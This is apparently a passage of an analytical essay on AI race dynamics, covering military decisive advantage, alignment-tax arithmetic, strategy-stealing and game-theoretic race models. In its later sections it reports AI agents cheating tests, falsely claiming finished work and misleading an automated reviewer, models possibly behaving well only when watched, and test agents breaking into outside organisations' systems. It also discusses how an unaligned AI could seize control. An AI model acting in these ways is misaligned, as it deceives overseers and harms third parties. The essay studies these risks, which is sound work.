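In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues explicitly in terms of military conquest. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

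The coalition wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which is a much smaller aim than ruling Iraq. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, lists the later American war in Iraq with Vietnam and Afghanistan as failures in which a far stronger power could not impose the government it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. Modern states could destroy the islanders but cannot get them to cooperate by any means those states would accept, though they also have little reason to try. A leader in the AI race that wanted to spread its values would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, but an AI indifferent to human survival would not.

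Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A country that has them can threaten a much stronger opponent with unbearable damage if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. *Situational Awareness* claims that superintelligence would overcome it by using better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

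Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined these routes in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Submarines are the hardest target. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that nuclear submarines have collided underwater. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through loudspeakers. Mobile launchers on land are easier to find, because analysts already have more satellite images than people can study, and AI is well suited to finding patterns in large sets of images. But the owners can cover roads with netting, build decoys and move the launchers faster. A cyberattack on the communications between leaders and their forces may be the most plausible route, since it would not require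 finding every weapon.

The attacker has to destroy almost every target at once, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The table gives the chance of destroying every target if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Failures would not be independent, because one unknown decoy design could fool the same detection software everywhere, and one successful cyberattack could disable many weapons at once.

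How certain an attacker would want to be depends on what it stands to lose. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike pays only if the value of success exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself. If I is small, a 95% chance justifies a strike when success is worth more than a nineteenth of D. A government that considered the loss of its cities a hundred times as bad as domination was good would want a chance of just over 99%. With 100 independent targets, that means destroying each with 99.99% probability.

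It would also have to trust that figure. Engineers can test a missile or a detection program separately, but nobody can rehearse the complete attack on the opponent, whose countermeasures may be secret. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that claimed to know the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would risk the country on that claim. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

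Leaders' caution may be a poor guide to what an AI would do. According to KatjaGrace's summary, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that how much ability an AI needs to take control depends on its values. An AI that cared about living people would have to find a fairly bloodless way to do it. One that didn't might need only a small edge in a single field where attack is easier than defence, such as biological weapons, and a way to keep its power running afterwards. An unaligned AI could therefore have a decisive advantage with a smaller lead than an aligned one would need.

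*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in the race to human-level AI, because the winner will completely dominate everyone else and the loser will have no second strike. But this assumes premise 4. The day after a rival builds such an AI, a nuclear power still has its submarines and can use them for a second strike.

### Windows of vulnerability

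A nuclear deterrent is hardest to overcome when the defender has time to adapt, and a fast takeoff might not allow that time. The United States began building the first of its new class of missile submarines in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that forces on such schedules may be unable to keep up if AI greatly accelerates the search for weaknesses. Netting and decoys take much less time to deploy, but a country will use them only if it knows it is in danger.

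Winter-Levy points out that some advances would be easy to miss. Rivals would notice an attempt to fill the ocean with sensors or build thousands of interceptors, but they might not notice that an opponent's AI had become much better at interpreting existing images. But armed forces are slow to test new technology and change their plans, which limits the leader too. A lead of a few months could end before the leader's military was ready to rely on it.

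Fear of such a window can be dangerous even if the window never opens. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that a state with effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, and that a leading power that expected others to build such defences might attack before it lost its advantage. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power. They add that unjustified fears could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. AI makes such errors more likely because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles.

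### Sabotage before the lead matures

A rival that fears a decisive lead can act before anyone gains one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states already deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, because each can sabotage the others' projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, a state could escalate from spying on developers to covertly damaging training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, and then to missile strikes. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not recognise the covert attacks as sabotage.

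This makes a lead in compute a liability as well as an advantage. A giant data centre is visible from space, and current defences cannot protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building it underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would lose years of its lead and still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

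An AI leader might seek two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its opponents in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but leave their nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Subnuclear dominance could still frighten opponents enough to provoke an attack, so a project might bring on a war that it was far from able to win completely.

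*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two conditions for a stable standoff of this kind: each side must be able to see enough of what the other is doing, and each must be able to sabotage it. Both conditions are harder to meet if the lead consists of ideas. A new training method is easier to conceal than a data centre, and if progress is accelerating, the leader's advantage looks modest until the last few months. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the case in which projects learn to resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, a situation they regard as dangerously unstable.

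### Compute, capability and months

Disagreements about whether a lead is decisive often come from measuring it in different units. The three units can come apart completely.

| Case | Compute | Capability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and GPT-5, summer 2025 | about 5 to 1 | about equal | 1 month |
| Equal chips, capability doubles every 10 years | equal | 1.15 to 1 | 2 years |
| Equal chips, accelerating growth, leader a week from its limit date | equal | about 5 to 1 | 1 month |

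The first row resembles xAI's position relative to OpenAI, and the other two are calculations. In a slow-moving field, a two-year lead gives a project a 15% advantage. Near the end of an accelerating takeoff, a project one month ahead could be five times as capable as a rival with the same chips.

None of the three is a measure of power over others. KatjaGrace notes that an AI could become more productive than all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if its copies worked for many different owners. A company that sells access to its best model is in roughly this position. A state also needs factories, weapons and an army trained to use them to turn capability into military power. Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on robots to supply most of these within a few years.

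### Stopping one dangerous project

Premise 4 also covers holding other projects back, which may take much less than world domination. Kokotajlo imagined that a project with an aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects instead of taking over the world. To stop a particular project, someone has to find it, recognise the danger and disable it in time. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how exposed data centres are, a major power can already disable most large projects, even if its own AI is second best. A big lead in AI would help mainly with finding projects and judging how dangerous they are.

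Large projects are the easiest to stop. Bostrom thought that a small project designed to be secret might be very hard for authorities to trace, and falling costs will eventually let small projects build what only large ones can build today. Preventing all of them from building a dangerous AI is much like destroying every submarine. If there are ten such projects and the authorities have a 95% chance of stopping each, they have only a 60% chance of stopping all ten. They would also have to keep succeeding for as long as anyone kept trying. That would require lasting surveillance of the world's chips, which is much closer to Bostrom's singleton than a single act of sabotage is.

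## What alignment costs a project in the race

Under premise 5, if a project did gain a lead large enough to hold back all the others, the outcome would depend on whether its AI was aligned. A common worry is that the leader's AI won't be aligned, because a careless project can avoid the alignment tax and put all its chips and time into capability. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

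*Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to build an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless. Between these extremes, Christiano suggests that developers can accept the tax or researchers can reduce it. How large a tax a developer can accept without losing its place depends on its lead, and the tax and the lead are easiest to compare in months.

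### The tax in months

Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from spending and better hardware and threefold from better algorithms. A project that gives up a share f of its effective compute then reaches each level of capability later by

delay = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln 15 months.

For f = 0.5, the delay is 12 × 0.693 / 2.708, or about three months, which is how long effective compute takes to double. For f = 0.9, it is about ten months. The table shows how the delay changes with the growth rate. The first row is for a field where spending and hardware stay constant and only algorithms improve. The last row uses Epoch AI's higher guess of tenfold yearly progress in algorithms.

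| Growth of effective compute | Giving up a tenth | Giving up half | Giving up nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 5 weeks | 8 months | 25 months |
| 15-fold a year | 2 weeks | 3 months | 10 months |
| 50-fold a year | 10 days | 2 months | 7 months |

The faster the field moves, the less time a project loses by giving up a given share of its effective compute, though each month then matters more. If a project's lead consists of compute, the growth rate does not affect how much it can give up without falling behind. A project with twice its rival's effective compute can give up half of it and still match the rival.

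A project's lead limits how large an alignment tax it can bear. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a project with a four-month lead could give up 59% of its effective compute before the follower caught up. The best closed models had about that lead over open-weight ones in early 2026. A company three weeks ahead of its nearest competitor could give up only 14%.

These figures assume that the project ends up a fixed number of months behind where it would have been. The delay keeps growing if giving up chips also slows the search for better methods. On the accelerating curve described earlier, a project that started level with its rival but had half the chips was 11.5 months behind after 23 months, nearly four times the delay in the table.

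### What safety rules would cost the United States

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated a real tax of this kind in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He estimated that America has ten times as much compute as China, which he considered worth a lead of one to two years. He then estimated the cost of the safety bills under discussion in California and New York, which would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

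Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. If training GPT-6 costs $25 billion or more, the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds another 1% for the rules he expects campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. Together, the two 1% losses would shrink the ten-to-one advantage to about 9.8 to one. By his conversion of compute into time, that is a loss of three to six days.

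Alexander compares this with chip exports. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Legal sales of advanced chips could reduce the ratio to about two. At 15-fold annual growth, a drop in the ratio from 31 to ten shortens the US lead by five months, and a further drop to two shortens it by another seven. He points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules say they fear losing to China but also support selling it chips.

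The tests look cheap because he guesses a high price for GPT-6. For a model like Grok 4, which cost around $500 million to train, the same $25 million would add 5%. He also considers a case where his estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such rules. Costs would then rise by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6, which is equivalent to a delay of about four months. That is still less than the effect of the chip sales, but it would use up the whole lead over open-weight models.

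These rules mostly require testing and disclosure. A company could obey them all and still build an unaligned AI, so Alexander's figure is closer to a minimum for the alignment tax than an estimate of it. The rules would also apply to every large American developer, so they wouldn't change the order of those developers in the race. A company that adopts safety measures voluntarily could fall behind competitors that don't. Some safety measures may help the leader, though. California's law makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a stolen model can erase a lead at once.

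### Whether compute buys alignment

Converting the alignment tax into compute assumes that developers can make a system more aligned by using more compute. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety methods should improve with compute. Its title plays on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of growing computation tend to beat those built on human insight. In one of its examples, a model spends longer reasoning about its written rules before it answers. In another, two AI assistants debate a question, and a longer debate gives people more confidence that the assistants are being honest. In a third, a guardrail estimates the risk of catastrophe more accurately the longer it runs.

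The essay sets out a research goal and does not claim that these methods already work. It adds that each method must be safe as compute grows without limit. If the better liar wins a debate, for example, a longer debate would only mislead people more.

A comment under the essay gives an experimental example. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, because the language model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers found that larger reward models reduced this divergence, but they kept the language model the same size, and in a race it would grow too. If the reward model always has to grow in proportion to the language model, the alignment tax stays a constant share of compute.

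Yudkowsky had argued nearly the opposite in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where "FAI" stands for friendly AI, roughly what people now call aligned AI. He thought that work on unfriendly AI "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". Many teams can each contribute a piece to a system that merely works, whereas the insights behind a safe one have to build on one another. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* summarises his conclusion that faster economic growth is probably bad news, and adds his view that unfriendly AI benefits more from raw computing power.

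An invented example shows why this could decide a race. Suppose a small team needs four years for the sequential work in alignment and four for the work that can be divided among more people. To reach a dangerous level of capability, it needs one year of sequential work and 15 of divisible work. The team would solve alignment in eight years and reach that capability in 16. With ten times as many researchers, alignment would take 4.4 years and capability 2.5, so the dangerous system would come first. AI that does research has much the same effect as adding researchers, unless it also speeds up the sequential work.

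Christiano appears to reject the premise in an interview cited in a reply to the LessWrong question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

### Alignment research by AI

Some alignment work can evidently be automated already. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on one chip, and post the result for the other four to build on.

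Each problem had three to five tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one test fails to improve. On all ten problems the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to optimise, their improvements did not generalise.

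For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. The conditions favoured the agents, because the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Much of the misbehaviour also remained. In two runs on agreeing with false beliefs, a full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to perfect behaviour.

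A race poses a harder problem, because the newest AI is usually more capable than any AI available to align it. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to design training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten problems to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, and the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

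For failures that people can already measure, then, the alignment tax looks small and compute reduces it. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on the rest. Some failures may appear only when a system works by itself for days, and nobody can study those with hundreds of half-hour experiments. The researchers warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is quicker.

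*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, centres its case on this contrast. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train one, test it and try again. But researchers can't safely give a very powerful AI the chance to turn on people to see whether it would. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system. People make such judgements badly, and an AI trained to win their approval will make the mistakes they are least likely to notice. A project with more chips can therefore produce more alignment research without being sure that its AI will be better aligned.

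### Copying the other side's strategy

Even if alignment were cheap, aligned AI might not be able to compete with unaligned AI. In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith distinguished two taxes. One is the extra cost of getting an AI to pursue any intended goal, which technical alignment research tries to reduce. The other comes from the goal itself. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies whenever lying helps, even if both cost the same to build.

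Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that the second tax is roughly zero. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, then each should end up with as much influence as the AI. People would then keep 99% of the influence over the future. The name comes from game theory, where in some symmetrical games the first player could adopt any winning strategy that the second player had. In Carlsmith's example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness competes with an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually use them for.

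This assumption is a rival to premise 5. If it holds, the future depends much more on how resources are divided than on which project comes first. A one-time alignment tax does little harm if aligned systems hold a large majority of resources. If they got only half as much out of their resources, a 99% share would become 98%. If the shares started equal, the same tax would leave the aligned side with a third. A tax on growth is more serious. If the unaligned AI's resources grew 10% faster each year than everyone else's, the aligned side's 99-to-1 advantage would disappear in 48 years.

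Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered alignment the most important. If people can build powerful AI but can't align it, then only someone indifferent to the result can use the strategy of building it.

Destructive strategies are also hard to copy. An AI that doesn't need a living planet can threaten to release a plague, and people cannot make an equivalent threat. A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it got half. Secrecy makes this worse, because a surprise attack works only for whoever strikes first, and the majority may not know that it has an enemy. This is a problem even if, as Christiano argues, an equally capable aligned AI could find the same plan independently, without people having to watch the unaligned AI and imitate it.

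Other failures come from values that take resources or rule out useful moves. People want to stay alive, keep their promises, think carefully about what they want, and enjoy some of what they have. If they put only a tenth of their resources into shaping the long-term future, an AI that held 1% of all resources and invested everything would have about 9% of the influence. Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust" that values growth for its own sake and would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Competitors who would all prefer to slow down can agree to do so, but a locust would have no reason to accept such a deal.

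Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption is not really true but is close enough to work with, partly because a majority can stop a minority as well as copy it. Some readers thought his list of ways it could fail showed that it was mostly false. In a race over the next few years, whether it holds depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. If attack is easier, a small unaligned project can do far more damage than its share of the world's compute would suggest. If defence is easier, a careful project does not need to be first.

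### Containing the careless

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares its developers to people racing through a minefield in which a single mine could kill them all. Careful projects have to move fast enough that careless ones can't overpower them, but slowly enough not to set off a mine themselves. He hopes the careful projects together are always strong enough to stop the careless ones from deploying unaligned AI, or to stop such an AI from causing a catastrophe.

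On this picture, no single careful project has to be first. Suppose four projects have equal compute, and three of them give up half for alignment. Each of the three falls about three months behind the fourth, but together they have 1.5 times its effective compute. How much that helps depends on the task. The three projects can combine their efforts to find and repair security holes in software, because many systems can do this work in parallel. But they can't combine their compute into a single more capable model unless they merge or share their work. If the fourth project's model can find attacks that none of the others can foresee, running more of the weaker models may not be enough.

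Careful projects can also help without being near the front. They can publish safety methods, protect their models from theft, or demonstrate a danger convincingly enough that careless developers slow down. Karnofsky expects markets to reward too little of this work. A product that behaves well enough to sell may still be dangerous in situations its developer never tested.

He finds the situation alarming even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. If alignment took only 10% more effort, the delay at 15-fold growth would be less than two weeks. But with many projects in the race, some might refuse to accept even that delay, and the careful projects would have to contain all of them.

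### Whether the leader knows what it has built

Premise 5 and the minefield picture are both harder to apply if a project can't tell whether its own AI is aligned. When a model misbehaves in testing, its developer trains it to stop. The model may learn to behave well all the time, or only when someone could catch it misbehaving. These look the same in tests, and the difference might appear only once the AI was too powerful for anyone to correct.

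Current models often fail in more obvious ways. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods their agents tried, even though the agents' task was to make other models behave better. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer.

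These failures are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a safety assessment that looks thorough and is wrong, even if no AI has tried to sabotage it. Their example is ten studies that each suggest a new model has no hidden aims but all rely on the same theory of how such models work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that the model has hidden aims, and that each study would miss them half the time. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of hidden aims to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would come out favourable whatever the truth. The remaining chance of hidden aims is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies based on the same theory would hardly change it.

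Events in 2026 showed that leading companies can be wrong about their own systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these incidents went back to April. Both companies were at or near the frontier and had safety teams and published safety policies.

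The incidents are weak evidence that these models seek power. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. But the models did things to other organisations that their developers had not intended, so on these occasions they were not aligned. The incidents also can't show which projects are safest, because a company that investigates its failures and publishes them will look worse than one that never checks.

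A careful project that finishes first may therefore still have an unaligned AI and believe it is aligned. A large lead gives the project more time to discover the mistake. But if it deploys the AI without noticing the mistake, the same lead means that no other project has an AI capable enough to contain it.

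## Whether a careful project should race

Whether careful projects should try to get ahead depends on whether the leader would use its lead to improve safety and on how its rivals would respond to the attempt. Several simple models address both questions by having developers choose how fast or how safely to work after considering what their rivals will do.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of an AI race that many later models build on. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't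 care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower holds back if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e.

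The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity therefore helps as much as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2, the safety level is 0.2 at enmity 1 and 0.4 at enmity 0.5, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster in the first case and 60% in the second.

This result doesn't depend on the leader's character. A well-intentioned team with a tiny lead would take nearly as many risks as any other team in its position, because it would otherwise lose.

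A leader that cared more about avoiding disaster than about winning could commit itself to complete safety. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The careful team loses the race, but the chance of a good outcome rises from 20% to almost 80%. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, and the improvement depends on having only two teams. If a third team is 0.1 behind the second, those two race each other, the winner's safety is only 0.1, and the leader's restraint makes matters worse.

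### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than willingness to take risks. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas for μ = 1.

| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
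|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every column, and the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its safety to stay ahead. But if teams already know their own capabilities, learning everyone else's can reduce the danger, as it does here at the lower level of enmity.

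Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

### Sharing the prize

The danger in this model comes from how much worse losing is than winning. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses winner-takes-all stakes to explain why the United States and China are speeding up when standard investment theory predicts that such uncertainty would make them wait.

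Developers could change the stakes by contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms that promise in advance to share extreme profits. If, for example, enmity is 1 but the winner has to give the loser 30% of the prize, overtaking is worth 0.7(s − Δ) to the follower and letting the leader win is worth 0.3s. The leader can then raise s to 1.75Δ before the follower would gain by overtaking, so a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.35 instead of 0.2. If the prize is split equally, the follower has no reason to overtake.

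Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories developing AI, from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. One laboratory wins a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and all three share the other half equally. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three.

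In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise the labs' joint value, would delay the finish to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.

The difference comes from what a laboratory demands in return for a month's delay. With N laboratories, it accepts the delay only if slowing the whole industry by a month would reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

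N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of total value. With Gan's values this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Three laboratories acting as one would accept the delay for 0.25%. Most of the excess comes from the contest for the prize. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates.

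If the prize were a quarter of total value instead of half, the laboratories would put about 8% of their compute into research and the risk would fall to 49%. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the risk would be 12%. So sharing the prize removes much of the danger in this model, though each laboratory still ignores most of the harm it might do to the others.

These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He chose the value of κ that makes racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, so the contest's importance is partly an assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 4%, and removing the contest alone closes 69% of the gap instead of 91%.

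### Racing without a winner

A race can be dangerous even if it isn't winner-take-all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that earn profits continuously and can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. If the more capable AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can happen that would end both companies' profits. Progress at top speed raises a company's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β.

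If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk of disaster is constant and below that rate, both prefer to race, so a permanent slowdown is unstable. A company that expects its rival to race anyway will race if the risk is below a higher rate, (1 − g)α. Between the two rates, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Above the higher rate, restraint is stable but constant racing is not.

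Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and safety advances at half of top speed. Then the two limits are risks of 5% and 10% a year.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If companies reveal new models only after a delay, either can race unseen and gain a lead its rival can never close. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint can be sustained with a delay of up to about six years if the risk is 7.5% a year, but only about one year if it is 5.5%. Close to the 5% limit, even a few months' delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

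This result differs from the finding that ignorance is safest because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by choosing a lower level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching and responding to each other, so each can hold back for as long as the other does. Real companies can also change course, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's model a better guide here. But the information has to reveal capability without revealing methods, which was the concern behind Anthropic's cuts to METR's report.

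### When some want to race

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up a common argument for racing as the claim that if we don't build it, they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so neither will stop alone, even though both would be better off if they stopped together.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in the interest of two competing states. In their model, each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the winner takes all.

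If two equally capable states both pause, each wins half the time. Under one of the paper's settings, a state that breaks the pause wins 82% of the time. With W = 1, keeping to the pause is worth 0.5 and breaking it is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so breaking it is worth less once C exceeds 1.6. A state that expects its rival to race needs a much stronger reason to pause.

| Winner's advantage W | A joint pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even against a racing rival if C is above |
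|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Below the lower threshold both states race, and above the higher one both pause even without an agreement. Between the two, they need to trust each other to pause. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite public letters, polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence doesn't show how governments would weigh a catastrophe against victory, and the 15% is a loose reading of expert surveys. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

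Holden Karnofsky objects that many of the actors want to race, so the race is not simply a failure to coordinate. Roussel and colleagues' model cannot represent such an actor, because it assumes that delay has no downside in itself. Two equal states in that model always do better if both pause than if both race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, companies prefer a joint race when the risk is low enough. Someone who thinks the danger is 1% a year could therefore refuse an agreement to pause that a more worried rival considers obviously good for both.

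If a careful state and a determined racer are equally capable, pausing cuts the careful state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the total risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%. If the careful state starts with a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning when both race, it can pause, still win 62% of the time, and lower the total risk to about 6%. This is a strong argument for a careful project to have a large lead, provided that it does pause.

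### How people behave when they fall behind

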